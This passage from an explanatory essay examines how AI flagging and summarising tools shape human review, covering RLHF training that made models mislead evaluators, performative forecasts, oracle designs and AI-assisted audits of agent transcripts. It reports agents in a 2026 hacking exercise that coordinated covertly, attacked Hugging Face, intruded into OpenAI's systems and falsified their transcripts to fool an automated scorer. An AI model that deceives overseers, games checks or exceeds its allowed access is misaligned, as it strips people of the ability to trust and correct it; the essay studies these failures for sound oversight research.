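If the caseworker followed up summary A, she would correct part of the mistake, because she would check why the employer's figure was higher and find the back pay on the payslip. But nothing in A or B would lead her to the school letter. B may do more lasting harm than A because it gives her no reason to open the file, and the claimant would keep losing $100 a month.

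This can happen without anyone intending it. If the tool flagged the claim because of a wage report, a language model asked to explain the flag would probably write something like A. If the same model were asked whether the wage discrepancy had an innocent explanation, it would write something like B.

### Noticing what isn't there

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) uses legal documents drafted with AI to explain why omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out a controlling decision, nothing in the text refers to it, so she can find it only by redoing the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle. He bases this on what checking requires and doesn't measure how often lawyers miss each kind of error.

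The argument is slightly too strong for routine work, where people often know what a complete document should contain. A caseworker who expects every file to mention dependants may notice that summaries A and B don't. She then only has to check that item instead of repeating the whole review. But her expectations don't help her notice when a summary omits something she had no reason to expect, such as an old letter about a change of custody.

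In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area took part in a simulation with 18 patient messages and a drafted reply to each. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited them out before sending the replies. Medical Economics reported that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes.

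Omissions don't seem to have been the main difficulty for Biro's physicians. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that they caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate. In the paper's own experiments, AI checkers were much worse at spotting omissions. The physicians' result counts against the idea that people always find omissions harder to spot, but four faulty drafts are too few to settle the matter, and a reply to one patient's message contains much less to check than a summary of a long file.

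### A census of AI note-takers

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox and the same colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. The consultations came from existing British and American collections or from scripts the team wrote, and none involved real patients.

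A language model searched each of the 565 notes in twelve separate passes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. The 5,898 that it rated as important enough went to two models from different developers, which were told to reject any possible error if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 possible errors remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

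In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note included a physical examination that described the patient's rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

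The products had no access to patient records, so they may have made more errors than they would in a clinic. Some invented a name or sex for the patient, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Without those two types of error, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The census counted errors before doctors reviewed the notes, so it doesn't show how many would remain in the signed versions.

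Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians who are asked to check flags may tend to accept them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these checks which explanation is right, so the clinicians who validated the census may have been deferring to its flags.

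### Why counts of omissions disagree

To see how much the results depended on strictness, the researchers had one of the checking models review 1,295 of the candidates again with only the instruction changed.

| Instruction to the checking model | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the candidate if that is at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

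An error rate for a note-taker therefore means very little without the standard used to measure it. Fox and colleagues don't claim that either standard is the correct one.

Strictness affects omissions more than most other errors, because calling a fact "missing" requires a judgement about what the note should contain, whereas a dose is either right or wrong. The strict models accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content but only 6.1% from the search for omissions. At the higher rate, the 1,284 omission candidates would have produced about 315 findings instead of 78, making omission the largest category.

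This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The audits also covered different products and consultations, so strictness may not explain the whole gap.

Another reason is that people disagree about where in a note a fact has to appear. When the researchers re-examined 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected 10 of them because the fact was elsewhere in the note. Some other methods count a fact as missing unless it is in the right section. That rule seems closer to the experience of a doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing, while the census standard suits someone who reads the whole note.

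How products compare on omissions also depends on whether omissions are counted per note or as a share of all errors. Suppose two products each leave out 20 facts in 100 notes. If one also makes 20 false statements and the other makes 5, omissions are 50% of the first product's errors and 80% of the second's. The second product's percentage is higher only because it makes fewer false statements.

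Counting the share of notes with at least one omission avoids that problem. In the census, that share was 15.4%, close to the 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The agreement provides limited reassurance, because those physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

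## Could a system built only to analyse learn to steer its readers?

Software can influence its readers without learning anything about them. In the chest X-ray experiment, a researcher chose the false "Normal" labels by hand, and they still led radiologists to miss cancers. But some tools learn from how people respond to them, and this training could strengthen their influence or even make influencing people a goal.

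The benefits tool might display "high risk" because a programmer picked those words years ago. If caseworkers treat claimants more harshly as a result, the influence is a side effect. Retraining the tool on caseworkers' responses can strengthen this influence by making persuasive wording more common, even if the software contains no representation of a caseworker. Unlike either version of the tool, a more capable system might use influence as a means to an end. It would predict how a caseworker would react to each possible output and choose one because her reaction would help it reach a goal it had acquired in training.

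If caseworkers began to distrust the words "high risk", the programmer's label would stay the same. The retrained tool would drift towards other words after some months of new records. The goal-directed system could switch immediately, perhaps to wording nobody had tried before.

### Rewarding confirmed flags

Suppose the agency wants to waste less time on wrong flags, so it retrains its tool every month on what caseworkers did. The training program counts each confirmed flag as a success and each dismissed flag as a failure, then adjusts the scoring rule so that similar claims score higher after a confirmation and lower after a dismissal. It never receives information about whether the claim was actually wrong, so if caseworkers make consistent mistakes, the tool learns those mistakes along with their knowledge.

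Say the tool starts with 200 flags about wage discrepancies and 200 about missing dependants. Sixty of the wage flags are right. Caseworkers confirm all 60, but they also confirm half of the 140 wrong ones because a wage discrepancy looks convincing. Eighty of the dependant flags are right, but confirming one takes a phone call to a school, so caseworkers confirm only 60 of them, and none of the wrong ones.

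Caseworkers confirm 130 wage flags and 60 dependant flags, so retraining makes the tool flag wages more often. Suppose it ends up producing 400 wage flags, 90 of them correct, and caseworkers treat them as they did before.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that caseworkers confirm | 190 | 245 |
| Flags that are right | 140 | 90 |
| Real errors that caseworkers confirm | 120 | 90 |
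| Correct claims that caseworkers treat as wrong | 70 | 155 |

Precision has fallen from 35% to under 23%, although the agency's own statistics look like progress because they show the confirmation rate rising from 48% to 61%.

The result depends on caseworkers being more likely to confirm a wrong flag about wages than a wrong flag about dependants. If they had confirmed every correct flag and half of the wrong ones in both groups, the dependant flags would have received more confirmations, and retraining would have favoured the kind of flag that is correct more often.

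Here the tool changes only which claims it flags. A tool that also writes a reason for each flag could get more flags confirmed by changing its wording. Caseworkers now dismiss half of the wrong wage flags, and more persuasive reasons could lead them to confirm some of those.

### More convincing, no more correct

Developers often train chatbots on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings.

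In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to review the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, using a model of people's ratings of similar arguments to reward it in one and a model of general chatbot preferences in the other. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple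 tests, which matched students' judgements reasonably well.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained models weren't just failing on trickier questions. In the run that used ratings of arguments as the reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's outputs, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

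Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' tests while failing others. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote.

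The approval signal is the likely cause, for two reasons. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't making less effort.

Developers may find the problem hard to detect. A detector that uses a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model.

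The experiment is limited evidence about flagging tools because the models were small even for 2024, the time limits were tight, and the outputs were answers rather than flags. A caseworker with an hour and the original documents might be fooled much less often. The result also doesn't show that either model had the goal of misleading anyone. Training made outputs more common if they resembled ones people approve of, which is enough to explain the result.

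### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agency could score its tool on later outcomes instead of reviewers' opinions. That would fix the wage example, but a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and describes a bank that predicts an applicant may default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

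Suppose the benefits tool forecasts whether a claim will end in a dispute. When caseworkers see no forecast, 70% of complicated claims and 30% of simple ones do. A caseworker who sees a high forecast asks for more documents, and this makes a dispute more likely. For every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the chance of a dispute rises by 2 points. For every 10 points below 50%, it falls by 2. (These invented numbers follow a coin-tossing example from the same paper.)

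The table gives the results for complicated claims. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many claims, where the outcome is 1 if there was a dispute and 0 if there wasn't.

| Forecast | Actual share that end in a dispute | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 83.3% has the lowest error even though it is nearly seven points too high, because it causes more claims to be disputed, and outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all of them are the same. Likewise, an exaggeratedly low forecast scores best for simple claims. A predictor scored on accuracy can therefore score better by exaggerating, because the exaggerated forecast partly brings about the outcome it predicts.

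The 75% forecast is performatively stable, a term from Perdomo and colleagues. D(θ) denotes the claims and outcomes that arise when people act on a model θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* helped to produce. The model behind the 83.3% forecast is performatively optimal, which means it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

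*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that data from a stable model's own use can't refute the claim that the model is the best one. This is a problem for auditors, who would find that the tool forecasts a 75% dispute rate for those claims and that 75% of them end in a dispute. The records wouldn't show that the share would be 70% without the tool. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case in which nobody uses a tool, so the framework alone can't measure the effect of introducing one.

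Whether a tool reaches 75% or 83.3% depends on how people train it. Ordinary retraining treats last month's records as fixed. If a tool starts at 70%, disputes occur in 74% of cases, so retraining moves it to 74%. Disputes then occur in 74.8% of cases, and the tool soon settles at 75%. This process never reveals that exaggerating would make the tool more accurate. But if a vendor gives three versions to three similar offices and keeps the most accurate one, it will choose the version that exaggerates, without meaning to and without the software having any goal.

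Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is well behaved and a small change to the model changes the data only a little. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), without such conditions a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that choosing at random among several models can always achieve a form of stability. It also proves that, under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, this random mixture can be turned into a single stable model.

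These results are all mathematical. They prove that exaggeration can be advantageous under stated assumptions, but an agency would have to measure how strongly its own forecasts affect outcomes.

### The argument over tool AI

The idea of keeping AI safe by letting it only analyse is older than today's language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

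Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, she can pick another. The software isn't trying to get her to go anywhere, so it has no reason to trick her. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and that a very intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

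Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that the phrase "summarises the calculation" hides most of the difficulty. A route is easy to display on a map, but if a system recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cancer cure, people can't check the prediction by reading an explanation. The system also needs some criterion for choosing one explanation out of a huge number. If the criterion is how good the final outcome is, a false explanation may score best because it gets people to do the right thing. If the criterion is whether people's beliefs turn out to be accurate, the system can score well by telling them something that comes true because they believe it. Yudkowsky argued that making analysis-only AI safe would need much the same expertise as making an agent safe, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain or that analysis-only AI was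 necessarily a bad choice.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the second step. Karnofsky pictured software that produces a report without optimising its effect on the reader, and Yudkowsky doubted that a system could be both that simple and that useful. Wen and colleagues' results give Yudkowsky some support, because optimising explanations for approval did make them misleading. But Karnofsky could fairly answer that a tool in his sense isn't trained on approval. The benefits tool fits his definition if it has a fixed score and a fixed label, but fits it less well if the agency trains its explanations on caseworkers' reactions.

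In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern raised a different objection, that people will replace tools with agents even if tools are safer. Having a person approve each action slows the process down. If that approval takes half the time of a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Gwern argued that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. Human review is also a weak safeguard if a summary leaves out a drawback the reader would have cared about.

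The economic part of that prediction has been fairly accurate. By 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to customer demand. This is little evidence for or against Karnofsky's claim that tools would be safer, and Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the shift to agents. In a benefits office, for example, the law may require a person to decide, however long that takes.

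These arguments were about how analysis-only systems would have to work, and none was based on an experiment in which such a system pursued influence as a goal.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took up Yudkowsky's problem of the criterion. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is superintelligent, acts to maximise its reward, and has an available answer that would manipulate people into releasing it. They then looked for a reward under which the oracle would gain nothing by giving that answer.

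Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. Someone asks a question about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down an answer. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and the system shuts it down, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is

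R = I × S

where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever they do next, so it gains nothing by influencing them. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so its best strategy is to give the result it expects if nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a diagram of what causes the reward. The diagram has no path from the actual state of the world to the reward.

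In the dispute example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 70% for complicated claims, because that is the share when caseworkers see no forecast. It would have no incentive to inflate the forecast to 83.3%. But once caseworkers read the 70% forecast, the true share rises to 74%, so the forecast is wrong when people use it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this loss of accuracy in a simulation. A small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, learning only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If they saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would have made 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. The simulation doesn't test the safety claim, because the network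 had no way to manipulate anyone.

For warnings, this loss can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to prove false, because they intend to prevent the harm. If a caseworker sees a warning and fixes the problem, ordinary scoring counts the warning as a mistake. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on what happens when nobody acts on its answer, which is what the caseworker wants to know.

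Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. If the agency hid 1% of its 400 monthly flags, the tool would have only four scored cases a month to learn from, and four claims would go without whatever help a flag provides. A hospital might find even that unacceptable. The automatic process must also be able to measure the result. And when a flag is hidden, staff must not ask a second tool the same question, because the first could then base its answer on what they would read from the second.

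*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world. The agency then doesn't have to hide real flags, but the answer is only as good as that model.

The design removes the oracle's incentive to raise its score by influencing readers. It doesn't stop an honest answer from swaying readers, or an agency from choosing among oracles by how persuasive their answers are. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers specified.

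Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A flag with no score or explanation comes close to this. Such an oracle still earns its reward when people read the answer, so the researchers warn against asking it questions where giving an answer can make that answer true. They also say each answer must earn its reward separately, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message.

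### A predictor with nothing to gain

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revives the case for analysis-only AI with a more detailed design. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another system's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

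Bengio and colleagues agree with much of the case against oracles, including that an AI which only answers questions still affects the world through its users, and that an AI rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Several forecasts might each come true if announced, which would leave the system free to choose between them. Their main defence is to train the AI on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the real world. Users could also ask what would happen in an imagined world that the AI doesn't affect, which is the same question a counterfactual oracle answers, but without the erasures.

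In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the nonprofit had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the theory more precise. It requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that happens after people use a prediction can affect how the predictor is trained. It also changes the training data. If a web page states X, the data records that someone claimed X, and the predictor must work out separately whether X is true. The aim is for the predictor to explain people's goals and biases without copying them.

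They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and that training does not reward moving towards them. As a rough illustration, if harm required 20 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be one in 10²⁰. But if a single flaw could cause all 20, the chance might be close to one in ten. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous patterns are rare.

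LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the work as "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI", but the paper itself makes narrower claims. It gives requirements for converting text into claims but no finished algorithm, and its guarantee does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. A Scientist AI with wage reports but no school records would be no better than tool A at finding missing dependants, although it should report its uncertainty. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the approach as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

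Consequence-invariance also restricts the people who run the system. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment influence which predictor comes next, because this would bring back the feedback that the training removed. The vendor who tried three versions in three offices broke that rule. Most agencies would want to break it too, since careful buyers normally decide which tool to keep by comparing results in use.

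## What changes when the flags concern the behaviour of another AI system?

To find out how an AI system behaves, somebody has to read a record of what it did. This is usually a transcript containing the system's instructions, its replies, the commands it ran and sometimes its written reasoning. Developers produce far more transcripts than their staff could read, so another AI model often reads them first and flags a small selection for a safety researcher to review.

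A caseworker can read an unflagged claim in minutes, but a single transcript of an AI system's behaviour can be longer than many novels, which makes it harder for a reviewer to check what the tool left unflagged. The model that checks the transcript for problems may also be the same model whose behaviour is in question.

OpenAI's 2024 experiments with critique models, which pointed out possible bugs in code, were an early form of AI-assisted review. People who used the models found more bugs, but the critiques also described bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers had the code in front of them and could check each criticism. In the auditing tools that followed, however, a model often does the first reading alone, and people see what it selects.

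### What an automated audit passes on

Petri, a free tool that the AI company Anthropic launched in October 2025, automates both the test and the reading of its results. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an "auditor" model receives a short description of a scenario, invents a user and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. A "judge" model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as flattery or awareness of being tested. A full run covers more than 170 scenarios, so it can produce over 5,000 turns of conversation and about 6,500 scores.

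Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge also writes a summary, a list of highlights and a justification for each score above 1. On most dimensions 1 is the best score, so if the judge overlooks a lie, the researcher sees a 1 with no justification to check. The highlights are meant to let a reader follow the audit without opening the transcript, which saves time, but a reader who doesn't open it can't tell what the highlights leave out.

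Meridian Labs tells researchers to open the transcript when the audit scores badly, for example because the model recognised that it was being tested, but sets no minimum share of ordinary transcripts they should read. It also advises comparing scores between runs instead of relying on the absolute numbers, because judges aren't perfectly calibrated. That is sensible, but the comparison won't reveal a behaviour that the judge overlooks in both models.

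Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, searches existing transcripts for chosen signals, such as a refusal or a failed command. It can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises reading "at least a few" transcripts before designing a search, then checking a subset of the results against human judgement, but doesn't say how large the subset should be. If people check only flagged transcripts, they can estimate how many of the flags are correct, but not how many relevant transcripts the tool missed.

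Researchers can condense the evidence further when they write up the results. For a 2025 report on OpenAI's models, Anthropic assessed conversations through Claude-written summaries and manual review. The report often presented excerpts or Claude-written summaries of "novella-length interactions", each meant to represent a much larger set, so readers had to trust Anthropic's choice of examples.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

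In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and intended to keep them isolated. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research tried to work out what the agents had done and why, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

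They spent six days at OpenAI and eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. The model searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers themselves read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts, but an AI agent had usually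 picked those parts.

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transcripts available to the researchers | about 1,300 |
| Analysis written by AI agents | well over 1,000 pages |
| Word-for-word excerpts of agents' reasoning in the private report to OpenAI | over 100 |
| Word-for-word excerpts OpenAI allowed in the published report | 30 |

### How one finding reached the report

According to the published report, some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. In one case, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and were looking for ways to fool it. METR found clear evidence of falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The finding could have been lost at several points before publication.

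OpenAI and METR had agreed on a scope of seven questions and a period ending on July 13. One question was whether agents had tried to conceal their actions, which covered falsified transcripts. The scope did not include the use of similar message boards in training since May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The recordings also had gaps. When an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, the transcript lost its most recent activity. METR estimates that its final set of transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A good enough falsification might also leave no sign in a transcript. The researchers saw only small, obvious tests. They would have expected to find some intermediate cases if agents had got much further, but they couldn't rule out that agents had done so.

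OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The METR team tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a nearly complete collection for the team's third visit. The researchers learned only on that visit that agents had successfully falsified commands, so a report based on the first two visits would have left this out.

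Even with the right transcripts, the results depended on how the search was worded. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. The researchers came across examples in follow-up work and added a search specifically for tampering, which produced the count of 96. That search still missed falsification by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

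Someone then had to read the flagged passages, but the researchers lacked time to read much of the analysis from several searches, including those on joint projects and team structures. They also depended on how the AI worded its summaries. In a different episode, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

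OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

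### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR lists three problems with delegating so much of the analysis. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two datasets. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its behaviour look more innocent or more impressive. They might also have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have.

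These problems affect claims that a behaviour is rare more than they affect individual flags. When the model flags a falsified command, a person can check the transcript. But METR also reports that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and checking that would mean reading everything the model did *not* flag. METR says its searches can't rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few. That caution seems right, since one search for deception had already missed the falsified commands.

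Without AI, the team couldn't have attempted an investigation like this in the time available. But METR also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, so the faster analysis was less reliable.

### Five remedies for missed omissions

A researcher might use a second model to check whether a summary leaves anything out. Fox and colleagues, who ran the census of AI note-takers, tested how well models do this with clinical notes. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202. AI judges read each note alongside the consultation transcript.

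The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the matching note without the flaw, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the results were 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions. The 63% came from a version that scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%.

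In practice, there is no complete version of the same note to compare with, and when given a single note, none of the eight could detect omissions reliably enough to be useful. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | More flags on faulty notes, but also on perfect ones |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Fewer flags on both |
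| Ask eight times and combine the answers | A small improvement in ranking pairs |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1% |
| Let software rewrite the prompt repeatedly | Gains during development disappeared on new consultations |

The explicit instruction was the only change that improved detection without increasing false alarms, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the omissions. Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because a missing fact leaves no text for the model to examine.

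The model did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this procedure caught 24.6% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but the note mentioned it elsewhere.

The first version may have had an advantage because it resembles the method the researchers used to build the test. But a cruder fact-by-fact checker with its own prompts ranked pairs about equally well, so the resemblance probably doesn't fully explain the first version's performance.

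The eight judges also had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning allowed, one of the rewritten prompts scored 67% on omissions, up from 55%. Models from another developer also did somewhat better on single notes. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to the results a safety team with a newer model and a larger budget would get.

The basic result transfers best to checking a summary against a transcript, because the task is nearly the same. It transfers less well to searching a transcript for bad behaviour, because a lie or a malicious command is there in the text for a model to find. Some failures are omissions, though, as when an agent doesn't tell its user that a test failed. A judge could list what the agent should have reported and check each item, but this would be harder with millions of tokens than with one medical consultation, which yielded about 39 facts.

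Problems are also likely to be rarer in safety review than in the test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 summaries leave out something important, and the better procedure performs as it did on the clinical notes. It would flag 37 of those 100 summaries and miss the other 63. It would also wrongly flag about 614 of the remaining 9,900, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct.

### Accepting a false all-clear

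A model that reviews code or transcripts may itself receive another tool's findings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this with static analysis, which examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each consisting of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven language model configurations judged whether functions were safe, with or without notes from an analyser.

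Some of the notes were false. Suppose a function's flaw was that it copied data without checking its length. A false assurance would be a note that the check was there, and a false alarm would be a note that the repaired function lacked it. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, which separates the effect of a false note from the effect of having any note.

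False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. A repeat on seven new models confirmed the asymmetry, though its size varied.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit did not replicate on new code. Checking each note in a separate step worked better. When the models were then given a list of the notes the check had refuted, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points for one model (p = 0.002). The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

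The tests used isolated functions, and the false notes were fabricated, so the results don't show how often real analysers mislead models. They suggest a risk for safety review, where one model's output often becomes another's input. METR's analysis agents, for instance, managed large groups of sub-agents. If a sub-agent wrongly reports that a transcript contains no deception, the agent above it may accept this more readily than it would accept a false accusation, and a person may never see the transcript.

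Liu and Gao did not test reports of that kind, and their remedy would be harder to apply there. A model can check whether a short function contains a length check by reading a few lines, but to check that a transcript contains no deception, it would have to reread the whole transcript, and it might miss the same passage again.

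## Which designs keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

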